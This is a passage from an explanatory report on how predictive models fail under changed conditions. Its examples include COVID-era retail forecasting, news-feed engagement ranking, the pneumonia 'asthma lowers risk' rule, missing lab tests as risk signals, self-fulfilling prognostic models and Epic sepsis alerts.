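The overall fall from 93% to 61% doesn't show whether the signal weakened for every product or reversed for some. If these figures are the share of correct predictions, accuracy might have fallen to 61% for every product. It might also have stayed at 93% for 56% of predictions and dropped to 20% for the other 44%, which gives the same average. In the second case, the opposite of the model's prediction would have been right four times out of five for that 44%, so the signal would have reversed for those products. Separate scores for toilet paper,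 flour and shampoo would distinguish the two cases, but the published accounts give only the total.

Other failures are easier to classify as stale signals. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that sales of casual sportswear at the clothing company Stitch Fix rose by 350% in one quarter, and that its human stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes because its recommendation software had fallen behind. A customer's old purchases of office clothes had become poor evidence of what they wanted next, but nothing suggests that the keenest buyers of office clothes now wanted them least. The list of products to "buy it again" in *Personalized Category Frequency prediction for Buy It Again recommendations* (2023) also went stale. As people shopped online more often, the list did not update fast enough for the most frequent customers.

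Not every model failed. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) tested sales forecasts for a distribution company in Bosnia and Herzegovina and found no significant change for its most popular items in the first 12 months of COVID-19. But a year-long average could hide a bad month, and popular items have the longest sales histories. By contrast, *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* reports that a fashion retailer's forecasts were suitable until the sixth week of 2020 and then became unusable. The researchers kept the old model's seasonal patterns and used sales from weeks 13 to 17 to fit a correction for the reopening of the shops.

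### Where purchases could have pointed the wrong way

Stockpiling is the most plausible source of an inversion in the retail data. Jay Schuren, a data scientist at the software company DataRobot, warned in March 2020 that people might have bought so much toilet paper that they would need none for months. Demand would then crash while the software was forecasting that it would stay high (Kahn, 2020, *This is not a drill*).

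Suppose a shop has 1,200 customers, each of whom buys a pack of toilet paper that lasts 12 weeks. Their purchases are normally spread evenly, so the shop sells 100 packs a week, and last week's sales are an excellent forecast of next week's. Then everybody buys a pack in the same week. The shop sells 1,200 packs that week and none for the next 11, because nobody has run out. High sales are now followed by no sales instead of more sales, because the customers all bought at the same time without using any more toilet paper than before.

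Kahn's article appeared too early to report whether the predicted crash came. Real shops ran out of stock, which spread the purchases over more weeks, and people at home all day probably used more toilet paper. The effect should also be smaller for food that spoils, because households can't stockpile three months of fresh milk.

Empty shelves create a different reversal. A shop's sales are normally a fair measure of demand, but they can't exceed its stock. Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* that recorded sales during the shortages were very different from the actual, unknown demand. Suppose a shop usually sells 40 bags of flour and 10 candles a day. The day after panic buyers clear the flour shelf, it sells no flour and 10 candles. Someone looking only at sales would conclude that candles were more popular, when flour had sold out because so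 many people wanted it.

This inversion is easy to anticipate and usually easy to detect, because a shop that records its stock can tell whether a product stopped selling because nobody wanted it or because it had run out. Adulyasak and colleagues suggest estimating demand from recent rates of sale and a model of how customers choose between products. The mechanism is clear, but they give no figures for how often sales ranked products in the wrong order.

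They also describe a more ordinary mistake, a spurious correlation. During the pandemic, people went to the supermarket less often and bought more on each visit. A model that chooses promotions could attribute the larger baskets to whatever promotion was running at the time and recommend repeating it. The promotion might have had a small positive effect or none, and neither would be an inversion.

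Ocado, a British online grocer, came closest to a documented decision in the wrong direction. When traffic to its website reached four times any previous peak, its security software mistook the surge for a cyberattack and moved to block the visitors. Human managers intervened, the company told reporters in a call that Kahn covered. The software had raised a false alarm about a level of traffic it had never encountered. A surge that would once have suggested attackers now came from customers, but the signal would have inverted only if quieter traffic had also become the more suspicious kind, and there is no sign of that.

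### Engagement and quality in the news

News feeds often rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, comments and shares. In the first hours after an attack or a disaster, alarming rumours may attract more engagement than careful reports, and a ranking based on engagement would spread them when people most need accurate information. Whether this is an inversion depends on how well engagement tracked quality before the event.

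The evidence suggests that engagement did not track quality well even when there was no emergency. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared a feed built to maximise engagement with feeds built from what young adults who use social media said they wanted. The participants said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds based on their stated wishes had even less in common with the engagement feed than a randomly ordered feed did.

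*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment that compared a neutral ranking of political and other hard news with a personalised one that gave extra weight to active engagement. The personalised ranking increased clicks on extreme content by about 20%, among both left-leaning and right-leaning users. Clicks on news that matched the user's political stance rose by 13%. This happened because people with more extreme views engage more actively, so their choices count for more in the ranking. Posts they like then become visible to moderate users, some of whom also click on them, which raises the posts further.

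The two experiments suggest that engagement was already weak evidence of quality before any emergency. They did not measure what happens in the hours after a disaster, and the extreme content they found is not necessarily false. Engagement could be even weaker evidence during breaking news, because readers have had less time to check a claim and have fewer accurate reports to choose from. To show that the signal reverses, researchers would need accuracy ratings for popular and unpopular posts, both on ordinary days and in emergencies.

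*The Role of Bias in News Recommendation* (2022) compared one week from each of three COVID-19 waves on an Austrian newspaper's website with a week before the pandemic. Reading sessions rose by 60%, and a recommender trained on the pandemic clicks suggested articles on similar topics more often. The result shows that a crisis changes what a recommender learns, but it does not show that the recommendations became worse, because readers may have wanted more articles on similar topics during an epidemic.

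Instacart gives a more concrete account of changing a ranking in an emergency, although it concerns groceries. When products ran short in 2020, the company automatically removed out-of-stock items from search results and put warning badges on items likely to run out. A customer searching for baking yeast in early April might not have seen any. The change replaced part of the usual ranking with a prediction of whether the order would succeed. A news platform would need a measure of accuracy within minutes to do something similar, which is much harder to get than a shopper's report that an item is out of stock.

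### Which remedy suits which failure

A price cap limits the damage from a wrong decision without correcting the signal behind it. It is quick and easy to explain, and it works even if nobody understands what has changed. But it needs an agreed normal price, which may be getting harder to define. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft charge different customers very different prices for the same trip. A cap offers less protection in a recommender because there is no single number to limit.

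A manual emergency mode can respond to information that the software never receives. Schuren proposed keeping two kinds of model, an efficient one for ordinary conditions and a sturdier, less efficient one to fall back on. It is hard to decide when to switch. People at Ocado intervened in time, but Uber took nearly an hour in London. The New South Wales agreement should shorten the delay because the transport authority contacts the company directly. The Dutch retailer bol.com went further, according to its podcast *Predict the Unpredictable*, and gave its forecasting model a measure of the pandemic's severity as an input, which is an attempt to measure R in the regime formula.

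Instacart's software shows an item only if the estimated chance of finding it exceeds a threshold. As a useful intermediate option, staff can raise that threshold without retraining the model. Instacart explains that models respond slowly to sudden changes because they need many new observations, and that adjusting thresholds compensates until they catch up. This works if the model still ranks products in roughly the right order. If the ranking has reversed, a higher threshold would remove the products most likely to be on the shelf and keep the ones that were out of stock.

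Shorter training windows help when old data no longer reflect current conditions. Suppose shoppers used to find an item 95% of the time but have found it only 40% of the time for the last three days. A 30-day average still gives 89.5%, a seven-day average gives 71%, and a three-day average gives the correct 40%. But shorter windows also make estimates noisier. If only one shopper a day looks for the item, the three-day average uses three observations and has a standard error of about 28 percentage points.

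A short window can also make an inversion worse. In the invented toilet-paper shop, a model trained only on the latest week would order 1,200 packs for a week in which the shop sold none, whereas a model with a 12-week memory would order about 190. Old data may also become useful again. *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19* (2025), which analysed the purchase histories of thousands of American consumers, found that online buying rose significantly in the first year of the pandemic but by 2022 was no higher than the earlier trend predicted. Adulyasak and colleagues recommend training on data from a mixture of periods, partly because many habits survived, such as buying buns with hot dogs.

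Lavoura and colleagues tested how well recommenders adapt while retaining what they learned before. They took book reviews from 2013 and 2014 and gave half of the books in the second year new identities, so that the software would treat them as unfamiliar. They then compared a model trained on the first year with one trained on both. Retraining improved accuracy on the second year by 0.28 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for two of the methods, but by only 0.18 for a method that recommends what similar users liked. That method also improved the most on the old data. There may therefore be a trade-off between adapting and retaining, but the evidence comes from only one dataset and three methods. The experiment also tested adaptation to new items rather than to reversed preferences. To test for reversal, researchers would need to keep the books' identities and change which readers liked them.

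The deeper problem in news feeds is that engagement was weak evidence of quality from the start, and no choice of training window will change that. Measuring value directly, by asking users what they want to see, is an obvious improvement, and in the 2026 study it put more trustworthy sources near the top of the feed. However, people may give answers that make them look good, and the software cannot determine which report of an explosion is true from users' preference for reliable sources. Surveys are also slow, so a platform would have to collect the answers before an emergency and apply them during it.

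Instacart gets a faster direct measure from its shoppers, because each order produces a record of what they found. Those records let the company detect the fall to 61% and start correcting it within weeks. Uber's software had no equivalent in Sydney. It could count completed trips and the fares people paid, but not the people who had seen the price and were still trying to get out.

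## Asthma and missing tests as signs of low risk in hospital records

Unlike Uber in Sydney, a hospital usually knows what happened to the people it served, including which of them died. But each record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received, so a patient may appear low-risk because doctors treated them as an emergency. In the best-known example, hospital records seemed to show that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

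### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would predict each patient's probability of death. Doctors would then admit the high-risk patients and treat the low-risk ones at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer than a hospital stay. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. It had 46 features for each patient, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results.

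One of the methods, a rule learner, produced rules that a person can read. One rule stated that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so the researchers asked them about the rule at the next project meeting. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. This early, intensive treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

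The rule described past patients correctly, but a hospital that followed it might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) identifies the false assumption behind the plan, which was that patients unlikely to die in hospital would also be unlikely to die at home.

The regime formula applies here if the regime is the treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of asthma patients receive intensive care, where 5% die, and the other 5% stay at home, where 25% die. The overall death rate for asthma patients is 6%, compared with 11% for everyone else. If the hospital then acts on the model's predictions and sends 95% of asthma patients home, their death rate rises to 24%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 11%. Asthma is as dangerous as before under each treatment, and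 only the share of patients receiving each treatment has changed. That change would result from using the model, rather than from an outside event such as a fire.

Nobody observed this reversal, because the project never used the rule on patients. Caruana and colleagues state that people with asthma have a much higher risk if they are not hospitalized. That is a sound medical judgment, but they report no death rate for asthma patients treated at home.

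The doctors' explanation for the low death rate was also an inference, and other studies suggest that it may be incomplete. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, found that pneumonia patients with asthma were younger than the rest and about as likely to die. Age could therefore explain some of the lower death rate in datasets that show one. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied intensive care patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Those with stable asthma had a 35% lower rate of death over 28 days, after adjustment for other differences. If intensive care were the whole explanation, this difference should have largely disappeared. Patients having an acute asthma attack, however, had about four times the odds of dying in intensive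 care, although the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 12). A "history of asthma" may therefore combine people at unusually low risk with people at unusually high risk.

### Why the project gave up its most accurate model

The researchers compared their models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If a model assigned risks of 40% and 20% to two patients who died, and 30%, 10% and 5% to three who survived, it would order five of the six possible pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83.

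On one of the pneumonia datasets, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, so the neural networks ranked nine more pairs correctly in every hundred. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight and adds up the results, so a doctor can read the weights one by one. A neural network passes the features through layers of weights that have no medical meaning on their own.

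A high AUC did not show that a model was free of the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same data as the training patients, so the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care. A model that predicted a low risk for them would score better than one that did not.

The project chose logistic regression anyway. That model contained the asthma pattern too, as a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number. The researchers could also have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, for instance, and a neural network could then recommend sending them home.

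That choice had a drawback, because a model that ranks patients by risk less accurately will send home more people who needed a bed or admit more who did not. Caruana and colleagues do not estimate how many. But the worry about undiscovered patterns was justified. Two decades later, a more readable model of the same data showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, two patterns the rule learner had missed.

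### How an expert can edit an additive model

The more readable model was a *generalised additive model* with a few added pairs of features:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each single-feature term is a curve that shows how much each value of that feature raises or lowers the score. A pair term covers effects that depend on two features together. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The training program first fit the single-feature curves, then ranked all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they explained the remaining errors. It kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

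The model's AUC was 0.857, or 0.854 without the pairs. The other methods tested on the same patients scored between 0.843 (logistic regression) and 0.849 (boosted trees). These differences are small, but the readable model was at least as accurate as several that people could not interpret.

The effect of an edit is simple to calculate because the terms add up to a score in log-odds, and the probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^−score). An invented patient whose other features add up to −1.99 has a 12% risk before the asthma term is added. An asthma term of −0.4 reduces the risk to 8.4%, so a hospital that admits everyone above 10% would send this patient home. If an expert deletes the term, the risk returns to 12%, and if the expert changes it to +0.4, the risk becomes 17%. The training program centres each curve to average zero across the training patients, so deleting one leaves their average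 score unchanged.

Someone still has to recognise that a term is wrong. This was easy with asthma, because the rule contradicted what every doctor involved believed. The terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease were less clear, and Caruana and colleagues recommended investigating them before making any change. The age curve is even harder to judge because it has small jumps at about 67 and 86. The first might come from retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second from doctors treating the very old differently, or from chance. A doctor cannot tell which from the curve alone. The same researchers also built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, far too many for anyone to check carefully, though automated searches for shortcuts might at least narrow the list. An expert can also mistakenly delete a surprising effect that is real.

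The right height for a redrawn curve is also uncertain. The records probably contain few asthma patients who stayed at home, so the expert has to guess how dangerous staying at home would be. The corrected model will probably score worse on the old records, where asthma patients died less often, so a team that judges every change by its AUC would reject it.

Deleting the asthma column before training can hide the problem. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features, so without the asthma column, the model could attribute some of the asthma patients' low death rate to wheezing, where the error would be harder to notice. In his slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) therefore advises keeping suspect features in the model during training and removing their effects afterwards.

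Even then, one deletion may not be enough, because a model can split an effect between single-feature terms and pair terms in many ways. Caruana's slides give the example of 10x, which a model could store as 5x + 5x or as 100x − 90x. Deleting the first part of each sum leaves 5x in one case and −90x in the other, although the two models made identical predictions before the edit. The training program reduces this danger by putting as much of each effect as it can into the single-feature terms. A sensible further check would be to compare the edited model's predictions for asthma patients as a group with those for similar patients without asthma.

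The unedited model is better for some uses. Caruana points out that an insurance company setting prices and reserves wants to know how many customers will die under the care they will actually get. For that purpose, the low risk of asthma patients is correct, and editing it out would make the forecast worse. The prediction remains valid as long as it does not affect treatment. If the insurer used the score to decide which hospital stays to pay for, it would have the project's original problem, because asthma patients could lose the care that lowered their risk.

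Another repair the regime formula suggests is giving the model the treatment as an input. This usually fails, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill people are. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. It gives a five-year risk of 11% for one example patient, a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribed the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, and not because the medication is harming her.

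Ignoring treatment causes the opposite error. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for statins that patients started taking during follow-up. Some people may appear at low risk because similar patients later took the drug.

### Test orders as a record of doctors' worry

The tests doctors order also reflect their judgment of the patient. High blood urea nitrogen (BUN), measured with a blood test, can indicate kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding. Most patients in the pneumonia data have a BUN of zero, a code that means "not measured or assumed normal". The additive model lowered its risk estimate for these patients, which suggests that doctors seldom ordered the test for people who looked healthy. Heart rate was coded the same way, with zeros for 91% of patients and no recorded rates between 40 and 120.

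The largest study of this effect is *Biases in electronic health record data*, by Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018). It used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients who visited two Boston hospitals during one year, and checked who was alive three years after that year ended. For 233 of the 272 types of laboratory test examined, simply having had the test was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die in 211 of those cases. The other 22 tests were associated with better survival, and they included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. A missing test may therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on why doctors usually order it.

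The researchers then compared how well predictions worked using the test results and using their timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be. A high count often indicates infection, and a low one can follow cancer treatment or bone marrow failure. Overall, 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. But among patients tested at 4 a.m., only 85.4% of those with a normal count survived, a lower rate than for patients tested at 4 p.m. with a low count (93.0%) or a high one (91.4%). Doctors who order a blood test in the middle of the night usually think the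 patient is sick. Whether the patient was already staying in hospital accounted for only part of the difference between the hours.

This comparison shows a strong effect of context but not an inversion, because it changes both the count and the hour. If the meaning of the count had inverted at night, patients with normal counts at 4 a.m. would have survived less often than patients with abnormal counts at the same hour. If, hypothetically, 75% of the patients with abnormal counts at 4 a.m. had survived, a normal count would be the better sign at both hours.

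Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found a similar link between illness and the amount of data. Among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, those in a much sicker class had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest. This link can still affect recent models. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, trained a model on 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients. A blood test shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it, so they repeated the evaluation, excluding complications recorded in the first 90 days after the laboratory data ended. The AUC for predicting death hardly changed, but for bacterial infections it fell by 0.062. Some of that fall may be due to tests that doctors ordered because they already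 suspected an infection, but infections also develop quickly and are harder to predict months ahead.

### What a missing test means when staff or supplies run short

A missing test is reassuring if doctors skipped it because the patient looked well, but not if they skipped it because the laboratory had run out of chemicals. The table shows three invented versions of a hospital with 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are seriously ill.

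| Conditions | Share of ill patients tested | Share of other patients tested | Seriously ill among tested | Seriously ill among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| Shortage that affects everyone equally | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Shortage that affects the ill most | 20% | 40% | 11% | 25% |

In the second row, a missing test no longer provides any information about risk, and in the third it indicates higher risk. By Bayes' theorem, this reversal occurs exactly when ill patients are less likely to be tested than the others. A shortage alone does not cause that, but it might happen if nurses kept up the routine morning blood tests on quiet wards while the staff treating the sickest patients had no time to take samples.

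An overall count of tests would be a poor warning, because the share of patients tested falls only from 42% to 36% between the first row and the third. The coding of the pneumonia data would worsen the problem, because a BUN test that nobody had time to perform would enter the model as a zero and lower the patient's predicted risk.

Research on changes in missing data supports the second row better than the third. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) describes vaccination records in which a sudden change in clerical practice altered the data but not the patients' health. The paper shows that the problem becomes a covariate shift if the model also receives *missing indicators*, extra inputs that mark which values are absent. That result does not extend to tests that doctors order because they are worried. In the invented hospital, the record shows which patients were not tested,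 yet their risk still rises from 3% to 25%.

*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) examined predictions of bloodstream infections from catheters at a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. It treats missing records as a possible sign of better health, since critically ill patients are monitored more often. It also gives a hypothetical example of how this sign could fail. If managers judged nurses by whether they ticked a box for each routine check, nurses would tick it for every patient, and an empty box would no longer be informative. This would weaken the sign rather than reverse it.

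*Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), a simulation study, warns that missing indicators rely on the reason for missing data staying the same, an assumption it calls "generally dubious" in routine health records. But its simulations kept that reason the same between development and use, and it leaves changes in the reason to future research. None of these studies documents a hospital where missing tests came to mark the sickest patients.

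A hospital could reduce the problem by recording why a value is missing. The reason may be that nobody ordered the test, that a doctor ordered it but nobody performed it, or that the laboratory lost the result. The second case is evidence that the doctor was worried. Time stamps on orders and results could supply most of this information without extra work for the staff. Recording the reason would not help when doctors stop ordering tests because they know the laboratory cannot do them.

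### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Doctors who act on a prediction may change the predicted outcome. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) argues that researchers should therefore evaluate a prediction in use as an intervention and measure its full effects. The usual practice of checking whether the model is still accurate can be badly misleading.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model of six-month survival and reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the people it was helping.

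In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. Sixty patients with slow tumours and 40 with fast tumours survive for six months, which gives the model an AUC of 0.60. The hospital then stops treating fast tumours, and only 20 of those patients survive. The AUC rises to 0.71 because survivors are now easier to tell apart from those who died. A monitor that tracks accuracy would show an improvement, even though 20 more people died within six months.

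Fast tumour growth was the worse sign both before and after, so its meaning did not reverse. The signal that fails is the AUC, which people use as a proxy for whether the model helps patients. In the simplified setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, either a rise or a fall in AUC can mean benefit or harm. For example, the AUC can fall because doctors used the predictions to save lives. Whether a change means benefit or harm depends on who received treatment before, who receives it now, and whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one.

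Their other main result concerns *calibration*. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, 10% of the patients given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. In the same setting, they prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either it did not change anybody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where the treatment had no effect. A hospital that requires a model to stay perfectly calibrated after deployment is therefore requiring one that does not change outcomes.

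The asthma rule would have been easier to catch than the radiotherapy model. If the hospital had sent asthma patients home and more of them had died, their predicted risk would have been too low and the AUC would probably have fallen, but the hospital would have had this warning only after the deaths.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model used to decide who gets ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital requires 10%, so it withholds ECMO, and the patient dies. After several such deaths, the hospital retrains the model on its recent records, and the predicted survival falls to zero. Fresh data helped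 Instacart recover from the shortages of 2020, but here the fresh data reflect the model's own advice.

These examples are hypothetical, but some evidence supports the mechanism. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, cites medical work in which self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions affected patients' survival.

The opposite loop makes a successful model look bad. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. Doctors respond and prevent deterioration in 30 of them. Only 20 alerts then appear correct, although 50 were. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients receiving the intervention rose by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true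 value, and the apparent share of cases that the model caught was about 40% too low.

They propose to correct the score by estimating how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented:

corrected share of correct alerts = observed share + (prevented cases ÷ all patients) ÷ (alerts ÷ all patients)

In the invented example this is 20% + 3% ÷ 10% = 50%, which is correct. In the simulations, the corrected scores closely matched the true ones. But a real hospital does not know that doctors prevented 30 cases. It has to estimate the effect of treatment from records in which sicker people get more treatment, which is also why the blood-pressure drug in PREDICT looked harmful. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. In the pneumonia project, the patients in danger were those with no alert, who would have been sent home because of their low scores.

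A *cluster-randomised trial* avoids these problems by measuring deaths directly. Researchers randomly choose which wards or hospitals use the model, then compare how patients fare with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both consider this the best test, but it is expensive and can take years, by which time medical practice may have changed.

As an alternative, van Geloven and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome under each treatment separately. For pneumonia, the model would estimate the patient's risk of death if admitted and if sent home. Doctors need both estimates to decide whom to admit, but making them requires records of comparable patients who received each treatment. Very few asthma patients with pneumonia stayed at home, those who did were probably the mildest cases, and sending others home to collect data would be unethical. A hospital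 could limit the model's advice to groups with enough patients treated both ways and leave the remaining decisions to doctors. The model would then save fewer beds, but doctors would continue to admit asthma patients.

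## Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 reached hospitals

The asthma rule was never used on patients, but by the time COVID-19 arrived, hundreds of American hospitals were using a model that warned staff about sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves a patient's chances of survival. Its early symptoms are vague, so doctors still miss many cases.

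The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the medical-records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. The original version is a logistic regression that uses data from the patient's electronic record, including antibiotic orders, to produce a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee responsible for such models at the university's hospital, described the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. His hospital set the alert threshold at 6. An alert prompts a clinician to reassess the patient, order more tests if necessary and consider antibiotics and fluids.

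### The model's accuracy before and after 2020

Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but researchers who tested the model on Michigan's patients got only 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted.

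The data covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%), and at the threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

Hospitals had that version when the pandemic began. In 2022 Epic released a second one, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and can be tuned on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

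Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUC of 0.89 in another large health system. They also cite a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi, in which the new version reached 0.90 and the old one 0.77. TechTarget describes a less favourable review, which pooled outside tests published up to August 2025 and found an AUC of 0.65 for the Epic Sepsis Model. Most of those tests probably evaluated the old version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

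How a model is scored matters as much as which version is used. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version, without local tuning, when each patient's highest score was used. Checking predictions hour by hour against the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

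### The rise in alerts at 24 hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the original model in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6, allowed at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with alerts |
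|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled. The number of patients fell by 35%, largely because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, yet daily alerts rose by 43%.

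The timing suggests two effects. At first, the share rose because the number of patients fell while the number of alerts hardly changed. Between the second and third weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by only 3%, but the number of alerts rose by 31%.

The cancelled operations can explain less than half of the rise from 9% to 21%. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would ever have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, a share of 14%. The other 410 daily alerts need a different explanation, such as sicker patients or a change in how the score relates to sepsis.

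### Sicker patients or a misleading score

COVID-19 filled hospital beds with severely ill people. Wong, Cao and colleagues cite evidence that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with it in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. A good model should raise more alerts for such patients. But COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, as bacterial sepsis does, so a score of 6 may have indicated a lower chance of bacterial sepsis than it did before.

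*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, presented this second explanation as fact. It called the alerts spurious and said the shift had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis", but gave no accuracy figures. The 24-hospital study, which appeared four months later and also had Singh as an author, made the more cautious and better supported claim that such a shift could have caused the increase. It acknowledged that the researchers had not evaluated the model's accuracy.

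Whether the alerts were spurious also depends on how sepsis is defined. In severe COVID-19, the body's response to the infection can damage organs, which fits the general definition. An alert for such a patient would correctly signal danger, but hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not work against a virus.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a study of nine hospitals by Patrick Lyons and colleagues. It covered more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022, according to Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the study found the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as those without it, despite a large difference in alerts. This counts against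 an inversion, which would have pushed the AUC among COVID-19 patients below 0.5. It does not show that the extra alerts were correct, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If COVID-19 had added five points to every infected patient's score, the AUC among those patients would have stayed the same while many more of them crossed the alert threshold.

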